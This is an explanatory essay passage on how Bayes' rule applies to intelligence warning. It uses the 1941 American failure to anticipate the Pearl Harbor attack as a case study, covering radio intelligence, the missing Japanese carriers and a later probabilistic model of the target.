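# Why intelligence analysts misjudge signals of an attack, and what the 1941 Pacific warning failure shows

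## What would correct updating look like for an analyst watching for an attack?

Warning intelligence is the work of detecting a coming attack early enough for the defender to prepare. Analysts seldom have a document that states the enemy's plan. They work from fragments such as troop movements, radio traffic, diplomatic messages and agents' reports, most of which would also turn up in a crisis that ended without war. As each fragment arrives, they have to judge how much more or less likely an attack has become, and where it would fall. The best-documented failure at this task is the American one of December 1941, when Japan's attack on the naval base at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii surprised the defenders.

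To judge whether the analysts of 1941 reasoned badly, we need to know what good reasoning from their evidence would have looked like. Probability theory provides a standard called Bayes' rule, which specifies how much new evidence should change a person's belief, given what they believed beforehand.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

A hypothesis is one of the rival possibilities an analyst weighs, such as "the next target is Oahu" (the Hawaiian island where Pearl Harbor lies). The prior is the probability the analyst gives a hypothesis before considering a new item of evidence, and the posterior is the probability after considering it. Updating is the move from prior to posterior. An analyst who wants to know where an enemy force will strike next holds a probability for each place, and the set of these probabilities is the analyst's target belief.

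The hypotheses must be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. *The Role of Plausible Reasoning Within Military Intelligence* (Blunt, Luckie and colleagues, 1967), a study for the US Office of Naval Research, points out that this is awkward in practice. An analyst can always set "submarine" against "not a submarine", but the second includes whales, schools of fish and wrecks, and there may be no single meaningful figure for how often such a mixture would produce a given detector reading. "No attack" is a similar mixture, since it covers calm, bluff and a crisis that ends in a settlement.

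The likelihood ratio measures the evidence itself. It is the number of times more probable an item is under one hypothesis than under another. Jack Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* (1972), gave the rule to his readers at the CIA in its most convenient form:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. Zlotnick gives the example of a report that a foreign power has moved troops to a border. If the analyst thinks such a move is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 2. Multiplying prior odds of 1 to 4 by this ratio gives 2 to 4, a probability of one in three. The revised odds then serve as the prior odds for the next report.

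The method was available in 1941. In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, which was not published in typeset form until 2015, Alan Turing stated the same formula, which he called the "factor principle", and used it to find cipher keys. The UK National Archives date the paper to his time at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, probably between 1941 and 1942.

### Evidence that fits and evidence that separates

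A piece of evidence can fit a hypothesis almost perfectly and still give it hardly any support. Nicholas Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* (1976) gives an example from the CIA's monitoring of the Middle East. An analyst starts with a 10% probability that Israel is planning a major offensive against Syria within 30 days. Jerusalem Radio then reports the Israeli finance minister saying that the country's economic situation is one of war and scarcity. The analyst estimates a 99% chance that the minister would say this if an offensive were coming. But ministers in Israel's position often say such things anyway, so the analyst estimates an 80% chance that he would say it if no offensive were coming.

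The prior odds of war are 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.80, or about 1.24, so the posterior odds are about 1.24 to 9, a probability of 12%. The remark was 99% likely if war was coming, but it raises the analyst's estimate by only two percentage points because it was also 80% likely if war was not coming.

Now take an item that would be rare in either case, with a 5% chance of appearing if an offensive is coming and a 1% chance if not. Nobody would have predicted it even if they expected an offensive, but its likelihood ratio is 5, so it would take the same analyst from 10% to about 36%. The size of the update depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, and an analyst who asks only "is this what I would expect to see before an attack?" leaves out how likely the item would be if no attack were coming.

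Evidence is diagnostic when its likelihood ratio is well away from 1. Intelligence analysts know the term largely from Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles he wrote for internal CIA use between 1978 and 1986. Heuer compares weak evidence to a high temperature, which tells a doctor that the patient is ill but does little to show which illness. He adds that analysts often find that most of the evidence for their favoured hypothesis also fits the others.

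The same arithmetic applies when an expected sign does not appear. Suppose an analyst would have a 90% chance of seeing field hospitals move forward before an offensive, and a 30% chance otherwise. The chances of not seeing them move are then 10% and 70%, so the likelihood ratio for an offensive is 1 to 7 if the analyst sees nothing. This is strong evidence only if the analyst would probably have seen the hospitals move before an offensive. Heuer warns that a well-run deception leaves little evidence of itself, so if the enemy is good at hiding, seeing nothing has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should change the analyst's estimate very little.

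### Combining several items

Weak items of evidence can add up. An earlier article, Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction*, gives the example of a gambler who draws poker chips from one of two boxes without knowing which. One box holds 60 red chips for every 40 blue, and the other holds the reverse. Each red chip favours the mostly red box by a likelihood ratio of 3 to 2, and each blue chip favours the other box by the same ratio. After 12 red and 8 blue, the odds are better than 5 to 1 that the gambler is drawing from the mostly red box, and after 56 red and 44 blue they are well over 100 to 1. By the same calculation, it would take eleven remarks like the finance minister's to bring Schweitzer's analyst past even odds.

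That calculation is valid only if the items are conditionally independent. Two items are conditionally independent if, whichever hypothesis we suppose is true, learning one does not change the probability of the other. Such items can still be related. Troop trains and cancelled leave tend to occur together because an attack plan produces both, which is why they are evidence for it. The calculation is no longer valid when the items are linked in some further way, for instance because both reports come from the same informant.

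Turing explained the condition using the example of a man who may have died of heart failure. The man died in his bed, his father died of heart failure, and his bedroom was on the ground floor. Turing's invented statistics give these facts likelihood ratios of 8/3, 12/5 and 10, which multiply to 64, raising the odds of heart failure from 1:4 to 16:1. Multiplying the ratios assumes that, among men who die of heart failure, those who sleep on the ground floor are no more likely to die in bed, and that the same is true among men who die of other causes.

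Counting one source more than once inflates belief, because likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the reports are independent. Suppose the prior odds of an attack are 1 to 9, and an agent reports that the enemy is loading transports, which has a likelihood ratio of 3. The correct posterior is 25%. If the same report also reaches the analyst through an embassy and an allied service, and he treats the three versions as separate evidence, he multiplies by 27 and arrives at 75%, though the extra versions told him nothing new. Zlotnick's remedy was to count each event once as evidence, however many reports described it, and to let the number of reports affect only the analyst's confidence that the event had occurred.

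Dependence between signals can also hide information. Blunt and colleagues imagine an exercise in which enemy ships fly either a black triangular flag or a white square one, half the time each, while friendly ships fly either a black square or a white triangle, also half the time each. A lookout learns nothing from the color alone or the shape alone, because half of each side's flags are white and half are triangular. Yet a flag that is both white and triangular can only be friendly. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for color and shape gives 1, which wrongly implies that the lookout has learned nothing from the two together. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on proof in court, allows for weighing such linked items as a group, with one likelihood ratio for the whole.

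The passage of time also complicates updating. The hypothesis "the enemy will attack within 30 days" changes slightly each day because the window moves forward, so a reassuring statement from last month becomes less relevant. Schweitzer's group dealt with this by dropping older items and recalculating from a fixed span of recent evidence.

### Four places where a conclusion can go wrong

An analyst can go wrong in setting the prior, judging the likelihoods, combining the evidence, or reporting or acting on the conclusion. It helps to distinguish these errors. *Hypothesis Evaluation From a Bayesian Perspective* (Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom, 2013; first published 1983) classifies the possible departures from Bayes' rule and shows that psychologists had used the label "confirmation bias" for several different things. In some of the cases it reviews, there may have been no bias.

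A prior may be too high or too low given what the analyst knew at the outset. Low priors are often right because attacks are rare, and *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows how a small enough base rate can outweigh any fixed likelihood ratio. If the prior probability of an attack on a given day is 1 in 10,000, a sign that is 100 times more probable before an attack raises it to only about 1%. But strong evidence can overcome even a tiny prior. Turing considered a cipher in which three messages all had the same two letters in the same two places. He put the prior probability that this followed a fixed rule at about 1 in 5,000,000, and the three messages raised the odds to about 60 to 1 in favor of the rule.

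Evidence cannot overcome a prior of zero, and Schweitzer told analysts never to enter one. Leaving a hypothesis off the list has the same effect. Turing admitted that his calculation was "to some extent fallacious" because he had considered only two explanations when there were many.

The likelihoods are judgements too, and an analyst can get them wrong by never asking how probable the item would be if the favoured hypothesis were false. A subtler error is to let the prior influence the likelihoods, which counts the same opinion twice. Zlotnick's example is a refugee who reported missiles in Cuba in 1962. An analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never send missiles there would also tend to disbelieve the refugee. Zlotnick also describes how analysts explain evidence away by adjusting the "no attack" hypothesis to accommodate it. Some items do not reflect the enemy's policy but may change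 it. President Kennedy publicly warned against missiles in Cuba to make a shipment less likely, so an analyst who treated his warnings as signs of a shipment would have updated in the wrong direction.

An analyst may weigh each piece of evidence sensibly and still combine the pieces wrongly, by counting the same evidence twice or by updating too little on many small items. The CIA's trials of Bayesian methods targeted this step in particular, by using a formula to combine the weights.

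Error can enter last when the analyst reports the judgment or a commander acts on it. Heuer notes that "probably true" can mean anything from 55% to 85%, and he asks analysts to report the relative likelihood of every hypothesis, not only the most likely one. A commander who reads only "attack on Hawaii unlikely" also cannot tell how much of that judgment came from the analyst's prior and how much from the evidence. Forensic work, as *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) describes it, keeps the two separate, with the expert supplying the likelihood ratio and the decision-maker supplying the prior odds.

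Whether to go on alert depends on the probability of attack and on how much harm would come from a missed alert (no warning, or a late one, before a real attack) or a false alert (a warning with no attack). *Reconciling common source, specific source, feature based and score based likelihood ratios* (2024), another forensic paper, derives a general rule for choosing between two actions. Applied to warning, the rule is that the commander should go on alert once the posterior odds of attack reach the harm from a false alert divided by the harm from a missed one. At Schweitzer's 12%, an alert is justified if a missed alert would do more than about seven times as much harm as a false one. At the original 10%, the threshold was nine times. The minister's remark therefore changes the decision only for a commander whose ratio lies between about seven and nine. A commander who thinks a missed alert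 is fifty times worse should have been on alert already.

### Surprise does not prove bad reasoning

If 12% is the right posterior, an attack will come in about 12 of every 100 such situations. Each attack will surprise people who expected the likelier outcome, but the surprise doesn't show that their reasoning was wrong. Schweitzer made the same point about his own office's figures, noting that an event may occur that was only 10% probable the day before. So a charge of bad reasoning has to rest on the evidence the analysts had and how strong it was at the time.

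Zlotnick conceded that these numbers are opinions, but replied that analysts who refuse to use numbers disagree just as much, only less visibly. He advised running the calculation several times with different figures to see whether the conclusion holds. This is a fair answer but a limited one, because Bayes' rule tests whether a conclusion follows from an analyst's own judgements, not, by itself, whether those judgements are sound.

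On the morning of 7 December 1941, Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor. Japanese troops had begun landing in British-ruled Malaya about an hour earlier, and Japanese bombers hit the main American air base in the Philippines within about ten hours. Japan could strike all three within a day, so an analyst who rightly expected an attack on Malaya or the Philippines could not rule out Hawaii on that basis.

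## What did American analysts see in 1941, and what did they conclude?

The officers who had to judge where Japan would strike worked in three places. In Washington, the Office of Naval Intelligence (ONI) and the Navy's war planners served Admiral Harold Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations. In the Philippines, Admiral Thomas Hart commanded the small Asiatic Fleet and drew on a radio intelligence unit called Cast. At Pearl Harbor, Admiral Husband Kimmel commanded the Pacific Fleet. He received radio intelligence from Joseph Rochefort's unit, Hypo, through his fleet intelligence officer, Edwin Layton. General Walter Short commanded the Army forces that defended the base.

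Many of the analysts' summaries and dispatches from 1941 survive, along with the testimony most of them gave to later inquiries. They testified after they knew what had happened, and their testimony does not always match what they wrote at the time.

### Two documents about Hawaii

In March 1941 the Army and Navy air commanders in Hawaii, General Frederick Martin and Admiral Patrick Bellinger, wrote a joint estimate of how an enemy might attack Oahu. Two months earlier, the American ambassador in Tokyo had passed on a rumour of a planned raid on Pearl Harbor. Martin and Bellinger ranked air attack as the main threat, according to *Critical Period*, part of the Army Pearl Harbor Board's report on its 1944 investigation.

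According to excerpts on HistoryNet, a history website, Martin and Bellinger thought attacking aircraft would most likely come from one or more carriers, which would probably approach "inside of 300 miles". Even a single submarine attack might mean that a fast surface force with a carrier was nearby and undiscovered. They thought such a force could arrive before American intelligence gave any warning, and that a successful raid might prevent the fleet from taking the offensive in the western Pacific for a long time. They recommended searching in every direction, as far out as their aircraft could fly. Because they had too few aircraft to keep this up indefinitely, they would need intelligence to know when an attack was likely.

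The *Index of Exhibits* from the later congressional inquiry records that the Army command in Hawaii sent the estimate to Washington with a letter of 14 April. The estimate described the form an attack would take but included no judgment on whether or when Japan would attack. Martin told the Army board in 1944 that, on the information available, he had seen no more danger of a surprise attack than Short had. Kimmel told the board that no intelligence had given him reason to expect an attack on Pearl Harbor.

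The second document was a message sent on 24 September by the Japanese foreign minister, Toyoda (1941), to the consulate in Honolulu, which had been reporting on the fleet for months. *Pearl Harbor*, a history of the attack and the salvage of the fleet, reprints a message of 21 February that gives the dates on which the capital ships left harbour and returned. Toyoda now wanted more exact reports. He divided the waters of Pearl Harbor into five areas, labelled A to E, and asked for ships to be reported by area by the consul, who could abbreviate as much as he liked. He was most interested in warships and carriers tied up at wharves, buoys and docks, and asked the consul to mention, if possible, when two or more vessels lay alongside the same wharf.

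Army codebreakers translated this on 9 October, and senior officials in Washington received it, but Kimmel and Short did not. Investigators later named it the "bomb plot" message because a bomber crew would need a grid of berths. Naval intelligence officers in Washington testified that at the time they took it as a sign of Japanese thoroughness, or as a way of shortening the consul's cables. Tokyo was also collecting this kind of information elsewhere. *Pearl Harbor Revisited* (Parker, 1994), a history of the Navy's codebreaking, describes Japanese messages about American ships and aircraft in Panama, Manila and several places on the US West Coast as well as Hawaii.

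### How radio intelligence located ships

The Navy could not learn the Japanese fleet's location from either document. According to an American assessment from the end of November 1941, quoted in *Catching the Fox Unaware* (Hanyok, 2008), estimates of Japanese ship locations were "almost totally dependent" on radio intelligence. Japan kept foreign attachés, diplomats and journalists away from its navy yards and censored its newspapers. The Americans could not yet read more than fragments of the main Japanese naval code, so they analyzed features of the messages other than their content.

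One method was direction finding, which measures the compass direction a radio signal comes from. If three stations far apart take a bearing on the same transmission, the ship lies where the three lines cross. The American stations in Hawaii, Samoa and the Aleutians could seldom do this, because they were more than 2,000 miles from the Japanese ships and lacked equipment and trained operators. Cast was closer and could usually get one good bearing. A single bearing shows the direction of the transmitter but not its distance, and the naval bases at Sasebo and Kure, though nearly 200 miles apart, lie in almost the same direction from Cast. The bases are roughly 1,300 nautical miles from Cast, and at that range a one-degree error moves the line sideways by more than 20 miles.

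The other method was traffic analysis, which is inference from the call signs, volume and addressing of messages whose text the analyst cannot read. Analysts first had to work out which ship or commander each call sign belonged to by watching which stations it exchanged messages with. Operators could also sometimes recognise a Japanese radioman by his touch on the Morse key, known as his "fist". The analysts could then see who was giving orders to whom. Layton explained this to the Joint Committee, the congressional inquiry of 1945–46, by comparing each fleet commander to a mother with her chickens. Messages normally followed the administrative chain of command, so when destroyers of the First Fleet began to take their traffic from the commander of the Second, the analysts inferred that he was putting together a force for an operation.

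They could also infer movement. In November the commander of the Japanese Third Fleet sent many messages to Formosa (now Taiwan), the Chinese island of Hainan, Indochina and the Palau islands. Then he stopped sending, though others still addressed messages to him. Hypo reported on 30 November that it did not know his location but had a strong impression that he was under way.

A ship that disappeared from radio traffic altogether was harder to locate. In or near its home port, a Japanese ship used low-power radio to reach the shore, and the shore station relayed its messages by land line, where the Americans could not intercept them. A ship in a navy yard suspended its own communications. Analysts in Hawaii could not tell these ships from one at sea under orders of radio silence. Layton told the committee that he had always listed such missing ships as in "home waters".

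Hypo wrote a daily summary, which Layton took to Kimmel at 8:15 each morning to discuss. Cast sent its findings by radio to Hypo, to Hart and to Washington. Both units mailed their raw intercepts to Washington, and Parker reports that air mail had cut the journey from weeks to days only for small packages. ONI's Far East section, under Arthur McCollum, combined the two units' reports into a weekly estimate of where Japan's ships were. The estimate relied on the same bearings and call signs as the units' reports.

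### The build-up in the south, October to 24 November

On 16 October the Japanese cabinet resigned. That day Stark warned Kimmel and Hart that war between Japan and the Soviet Union was a strong possibility and that Japan might also attack the United States and Britain. The Army's planners thought the warning was too strong. On 20 October the Army told Short and the other commanders that it expected no abrupt change in Japanese foreign policy.

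Hypo was meanwhile reporting unusual activity in the traffic. On 21 October it noted a Japanese message whose range of addressees suggested a large operation over a long distance. The next day it wrote of a growing impression that such an operation was in progress in three regions: the Mandates (the Marshall, Caroline and Mariana islands, which Japan governed), the area from Formosa to Indochina, and the Kurile islands north of Japan.

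The Japanese navy changed the call signs of its fleet and air units on 1 November. Hypo's analysts had expected this, since call signs normally lasted about six months. They re-identified the major fleets at once and the individual ships more slowly. On 3 November they saw an unfamiliar addressee, the "1st Air Fleet", and could conclude only that it seemed to hold a high position in Japanese naval aviation. This command held Japan's carriers, which the navy had previously divided among its other fleets.

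A change in procedure on 5 November did more damage. Until then, Tokyo had addressed each message to its recipients by their call signs. Now it used a general call sign, such as one for all ships, and put the recipients' names inside the encrypted text. Layton later described the resulting calls as "addressed to nobody from nobody". Hypo reported the change to Kimmel on 6 November, and Rochefort speculated that it meant the end of message headings.

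Enough radio traffic still followed the old pattern for Hypo to watch a force take shape. From mid-November, Layton testified, he and Kimmel talked daily about the commander of the Second Fleet, who was acquiring units from other fleets. The radio traffic linked him only with southern addresses. Layton had seen the same thing in February 1941, when Japan used a show of force to settle a border dispute between Thailand and French Indochina, and again in July, when it occupied bases in southern Indochina. In July, decrypts sent from Washington had confirmed what the radio traffic suggested.

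The large carriers seemed to have no part in this. Hypo's summaries placed *Akagi* at Sasebo and other carriers at Kure on 10 November, and most carriers in port in home waters on 14 November. *Akagi* was the flagship of the strike force, the six carriers that would attack Pearl Harbor. Some summaries connected unnamed carriers with the Mandates, though Hypo marked one such identification as doubtful. On 22 November Cast took a bearing of 28 degrees on *Akagi*'s call sign and put the ship at Sasebo. Two days later it took the same bearing but put the ship at Kure. By then *Akagi* was in the Kuriles, and Japanese radiomen ashore were using its call sign to deceive listeners.

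### The warnings of 24 and 27 November

By late November officials in Washington were also reading Tokyo's instructions to its negotiators. A message of 22 November, which the Army translated the same day, set 29 November as the last date for an agreement. Tokyo wrote that after that date "things are automatically going to happen", but did not explain what those things were.

Stark cabled his commanders on 24 November. The message, which a wartime Navy investigation filed as *Exhibit No. 7 (Hart Inquiry)* (1941), went for action to Hart, Kimmel and the naval districts covering the US West Coast and Panama. Stark considered a favourable outcome to the talks very doubtful. He wrote that this, together with Japanese statements and military movements, pointed to the possibility of a "surprise aggressive movement in any direction including attack on Philippines or Guam". He asked the recipients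 to tell senior Army officers in their areas and to keep the message secret to avoid triggering Japanese action.

Hypo's *Communication Intelligence Summary, 24 November, 1941* described the commander of the Second Fleet as the head of a task force drawn from the First and Second Fleets, with Carrier Division Three and shore-based air units. Carrier Division Three was a smaller unit that the analysts had repeatedly linked to the south. Hypo reported no definite indication of where the other carriers were.

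Kimmel wanted to know whether the other stations agreed with Hypo, so he ordered it to send its conclusions to Washington, Hart and Cast. Parker prints the full dispatch, dated 26 November, Greenwich time. In it, Hypo listed the units under the Second Fleet's commander and reported that some were moving towards Formosa and South China. It also reported a strong force of submarines and air groups near the Marshall Islands, with "at least one aircraft carrier" and probably a third of Japan's submarines. Hypo concluded that a strong force might be preparing to operate in south-east Asia, while parts of it might operate from the Marshalls and Palau.

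Cast replied within a day to Kimmel, Hart, Hypo and Washington. It agreed that the Second Fleet's commander was directing the operation, and described his force as two sections, one for South China and one for the Mandates. It disagreed about the carriers, and could not confirm that any carriers or submarines were in the Mandates, although it expected Carrier Division Three to operate there. Its best indications were that all known carriers of the First and Second Fleets "are still in Sasebo-Kure area". These included the large carriers, which had belonged to those fleets before the reorganisation. Cast added, "This evaluation is considered reliable." Its opinion carried weight because Stark had ordered Hart on 24 November to collect and evaluate all such reports, including Hypo's.

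ONI had reached the same view of the carriers on 25 November, when its weekly estimate put all of them at Sasebo or Kure. Hypo came to agree, and reported in its 27 November summary that the carriers were still in home waters.

The most famous of the warnings followed on 27 November. Admiral Richmond Kelly Turner, the Navy's chief war planner, testified that he prepared it after talking to Stark, according to *The War Warning of November 27th*, a narrative of the evidence. The text, filed as *Exhibit No. 8 (Hart Inquiry)* (1941), began "This despatch is to be considered a war warning". Stark told Hart and Kimmel that the negotiations had ceased and that he expected an aggressive Japanese move within the next few days. He wrote that the number and equipment of Japanese troops and the organisation of the naval task forces indicated an amphibious expedition against "either the Philippines Thai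 or Kra Peninsula or possibly Borneo". The Kra Peninsula is the narrow strip of land that joins Malaya to the rest of Asia. Stark ordered Kimmel and Hart to carry out "an appropriate defensive deployment" in preparation for their tasks under the war plan. Guam and Samoa had separate orders to guard against sabotage.

Hawaii was not on the list. Layton believed that dispatches from Hypo and Cast had helped prompt the warning. He recalled that the warning fitted what he and the rest of the staff already believed.

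The Army sent its own warning to Short on 27 November, telling him that Japan's future action was unpredictable and that hostile action was possible at any moment. Short thought sabotage was the main danger and prepared for that. Army intelligence thought Japan had about five divisions on the way south and would move first against Thailand, according to a cable home from R. G. Casey, the Australian minister in Washington.

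### The missing carriers

On 30 November Cast heard *Akagi*'s call sign again, on a bearing of 27 degrees, with the carrier in direct radio contact with several merchant ships. Kimmel asked Layton about the entry. Layton thought the ships were probably tankers and the carrier was going to get oil. Rochefort later testified that he had taken the radio traffic as the start of an exercise or operation.

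The summary for 30 November also reported a carrier in the Mandates, on indirect evidence. Hypo had identified destroyers there of a type that normally followed carriers to rescue the crews of crashed aircraft. If the carrier was keeping radio silence, such destroyers might be the only clue. Hypo noted that it had no confirmation. The Japanese navy had detached these destroyers from the carriers to reinforce its forces in the islands, and Layton told the committee that the deduction was "right at the time but incorrect in fact".

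On 1 December the Japanese navy changed its fleet call signs again, after one month instead of the usual six. Hypo called this "an additional progressive step in preparing for active operations on a large scale", and Kimmel underlined the sentence in pencil. The change also made the identifications analysts had built up in November useless. Layton put the number of new call signs at twelve to fifteen thousand.

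ONI sent Stark its weekly memorandum on fleet locations the same day. In it, McCollum placed all six carriers of the strike force at Kure or on the southern island of Kyushu, and the battleships *Hiei* and *Kirishima* at Sasebo or Kure. Turner's daily summary, written in the same building, put three carriers in the Mandates. The strike force had sailed from the Kuriles on 26 November with both battleships and was heading east across the northern Pacific.

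Kimmel had asked Layton for a list of his own. Layton typed it on 1 December and was positive that he delivered it on the 2nd. Hanyok reports that it placed at least four carriers near Formosa and one in the Marshalls. Layton left out Carrier Divisions One and Two, which together had four of the strike force's six carriers. He told the committee that neither had appeared as sender or addressee in identifiable traffic for at least 15 and possibly 25 days.

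By Layton's account, Kimmel said, "What, you do not know where the carriers are?" and asked whether they "could be rounding Diamond Head [the headland beside Honolulu] and you wouldn't know it". Layton answered that he hoped someone would have sighted them before then. He thought Kimmel was stressing how little they knew, not suggesting that the carriers were really there. According to Hanyok, Layton told Kimmel that if he had to guess, he would put the missing carriers near Kure, probably refitting after recent operations. Kimmel did not tell Short that intelligence had lost track of the carriers, according to the Department of Defense's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995).

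Layton later explained his guess. He knew that a force with sealed orders could move almost anywhere if it kept off the air and nobody sighted it. But a silent force usually still receives messages. He said he would have thought of radio silence first if Tokyo had addressed the carriers in any of its thousands of messages. He had not seen them addressed even once, so he believed they had no part in the operation. He also thought of July 1941. As he remembered it, the carriers had dropped out of the traffic that month and stayed in home waters, ready to cover the expedition to Indochina if the Americans reacted. His memory does not match all of Hypo's reports from that month, because on 16 July Hypo had put the carrier *Hiryu*, and probably others, near Formosa.

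Layton told the committee that he saw no difference between the earlier silences and this one. Kimmel counted seven periods of similar uncertainty in the six months before the attack. Rochefort testified in 1944 that there had been "great unease" about the lack of carrier traffic, though nobody had considered it a bad sign in itself. In December, Layton thought the carriers were in home waters, ready to meet the US fleet if it moved against Japan after an attack in south-east Asia. He testified that he had never raised the possibility that they were nearing Oahu with their radios silent, and that he wished he had.

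### The last days

Evidence of a southward movement grew stronger as traces of the carriers faded. The American naval attaché in Shanghai had reported troop transports heading south-west in the last week of November. On 30 November Stark ordered Hart to search by air between Manila and Cam Ranh Bay in Indochina. Hart's report of 2 December, in the exhibits of the Joint Committee, describes 21 transports at anchor in the bay and three submarines off the coast heading south.

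Hypo's summary for 2 December recorded "almost a complete blank of information on the carriers". Its analysts had partly identified more than 200 of the new call signs, but none belonged to a carrier, and they concluded that carrier traffic was "at a low ebb". They had no information on carriers on 3 December, and on 5 December they had seen no traffic from the carriers' commander. But in a technical log sent to other radio intelligence units, Hypo still gave locations for the carriers, which it believed were at Sasebo on 3 December and near Kyushu on the 4th and 5th. Another bearing from Cast, on 4 December, put *Akagi* near Kure.

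On 3 December Stark's office told Kimmel, Hart, Hypo and Cast that Tokyo had sent "categoric and urgent instructions" the day before to its missions in Hong Kong, Singapore, Batavia (now Jakarta), Manila, Washington and London. The missions were to destroy most of their codes and ciphers at once and burn other secret documents. A second dispatch reported the destruction of "purple" machines. Kimmel asked Layton what a purple machine was. Layton did not know, and learned from the fleet security officer that it was an electric machine for coding Japanese diplomatic messages.

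Japan ordered diplomatic posts in several cities to destroy most of their codes. Washington took the orders as a sign that war was close, and on 4 December the Navy told some of its own outlying stations to burn their codes. Kimmel later testified that he had noticed the word "most" and had seen the orders as a precaution. Japan had reason to take one, because Britain and the United States might respond to an attack in south-east Asia by declaring war and seizing its embassies. The list of cities sent to Kimmel did not include Honolulu.

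On 6 December Hart received confirmation that a Japanese invasion force was crossing the Gulf of Siam, towards Thailand and Malaya. He ordered a division of destroyers to Singapore to join the British. His diary shows that he regarded the movements mainly as a threat to Thailand and the British. Hypo's summary for that day did not mention carriers, and it did not reach Kimmel until after the attack.

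The secretaries of state, war and the navy met in Washington on the morning of 7 December, about three hours before the first bombs fell. Their papers included an ONI report on the world's warships, which placed all six carriers and both battleships of the Japanese strike force at Sasebo or Kure. Station Cast took another bearing on *Akagi* that morning and located it south of Kyushu. Cast's report reached Kimmel's headquarters as the first wave of aircraft attacked the fleet.

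### The signals in date order

| Date (1941) | Signal | Reading at the time | Target it seemed to indicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Martin and Bellinger's joint estimate | A carrier raid could arrive without warning; no view on whether or when | Oahu |
| 9 October | Translation of Tokyo's request for ship positions at Pearl Harbor by area | Japanese thoroughness, or a way to shorten cables | None |
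| 16 October | Resignation of the Japanese cabinet | Navy: war with the Soviet Union a strong possibility. Army: no abrupt change | Soviet Union; possibly the United States and Britain |
| 1 November | New fleet call signs | Expected change after six months | None |
| 5 November | Tokyo hides the addressees of its messages | A change that made units harder to identify | None |
| Mid-November | Second Fleet's commander gathers units and exchanges messages with southern bases | A task force is forming, as in February and July | South-east Asia |
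| 22–27 November | Cast's bearings on *Akagi* and other carriers | The large carriers are in home waters | None |
| 24 November | Failing talks and Japanese movements, as Stark described them | Surprise move possible in any direction | Philippines, Guam |
| 26 November | Hypo's estimate of the task force | Strong force going south, with at least one carrier in the Marshalls | South-east Asia, with support from the Marshalls and Palau |
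| 26 November | Cast's reply | Same force in two sections; large carriers at Sasebo or Kure | South China Sea area and the Mandates |
| 27 November | Japanese troops and task forces, as described in the "war warning" | Amphibious attack within days | Philippines, Thailand, Kra Peninsula, possibly Borneo |
| 30 November | *Akagi*'s call sign heard with merchant ships | Refuelling (Layton); an exercise or operation (Rochefort) | None |
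| 1 December | Fleet call signs change after one month | Large-scale operations are near | None by itself; Hypo connected it with the southern force |
| 1 December | ONI's fleet-location memorandum | All six carriers at Kure or on Kyushu | None |
| 2 December | Almost no information on the carriers | In home waters, as a covering force | None |
| 2–6 December | Transports at Cam Ranh Bay, then an invasion force in the Gulf of Siam | The expected southern attack is beginning | Thailand, Malaya |
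| 3 December | Japanese missions told to destroy codes | Washington: war is close. Kimmel: a precaution | South-east Asia (Kimmel) |

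## What would Bayesian inference have said about the target?

The officers of 1941 gave their estimates in words, so we can't know what probabilities they had in mind. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) supplied their own numbers. They calculated how an analyst in the Navy's War Plans Division, which Turner ran, should have updated their beliefs about the target between 27 November and 6 December.

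The calculation assigns probabilities to Japan's intentions, projects where its carriers could go, revises both as radio reports arrive, and weighs the consequences of issuing a warning against those of staying quiet. Blum and Paté-Cornell offer it as advice on how analysts should reason and don't try to describe how the officers of 1941 did. A gap between their results and the historical record is therefore evidence of bad reasoning only if their numbers are reasonable for an analyst of that time.

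### Six targets and two kinds of orders

The model tracks the Japanese carriers as a single force that can attack only one place at a time. Blum and Paté-Cornell distinguish the force's target, the place its aircraft would strike, from Japan's next objective, the territory its high command wanted to occupy. The two can differ because a force covering an invasion of Borneo might first bomb American ships in Manila Bay.

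They took five possible targets from an Army analysis of July 1941, which listed Manila Bay, Singapore with the Kra Peninsula, Borneo, Thailand and the Kuriles but did not mention Hawaii. They added Oahu as a sixth because reports passing through the War Plans Division in November warned that Japan might act "unpredictably". They argue that in one of these reports the word was clearly a euphemism for an attack on the Pacific Fleet and nearby aircraft, in either the Philippines or Hawaii.

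To get from Japan's objective to its target, the analyst has to make two more judgments. The first is whether the Japanese commander would see American ships and aircraft as a threat to his objective, in which case he might strike them first, at Manila Bay or Oahu. The second is how likely Japan is to do something unpredicted, since Oahu can be the target only if it does.

The force may have immediate orders, under which it goes straight to its target, or delayed orders, under which it may call at ports, steam slowly or do something else on the way. Blum and Paté-Cornell split each target's probability evenly between the two, which gives twelve combinations of target and orders.

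The rest of the analysis depends on listing Oahu as a possible target. An analyst who worked only from the Army's five objectives would have given it a probability of zero, and no evidence could have raised that. Hindsight could most easily have influenced the decision to list Oahu. But Martin and Bellinger had described a carrier raid on Oahu in detail in March, so an analyst could have listed it without knowing what was coming. Deciding how much probability to give it is harder.

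### What the reports of late November should have changed

The first revision of the belief about the target uses Stark's 24 November report of the breakdown of talks with Japan and the report that two Japanese task forces were forming, one in the South China Sea and one in the Mandates. The table gives Blum and Paté-Cornell's probabilities before and after this revision.

| Place | Carrier force's target, before | After | Japan's next objective, before | After |
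|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manila Bay | 55.3% | 85.5% | 15% | 25.7% |
| Oahu | 6.2% | 9.5% | not on the list | not on the list |
| Borneo | 3.9% | 2.0% | 25% | 38.9% |
| Thailand | 17.6% | 1.6% | 30% | 12% |
| Singapore and Kra | 2.5% | 1.2% | 15% | 23.3% |
| Kuriles | 14.5% | 0.1% | 15% | 0.07% |

Manila Bay was already the most likely target before either report, even though it had only a 15% chance of being Japan's next objective. This is because of the assumption that Japan might well want American forces out of the way first. Together, the two reports raised the odds of Manila Bay over Thailand from about 3 to 1 to about 53 to 1, a likelihood ratio of about 17.

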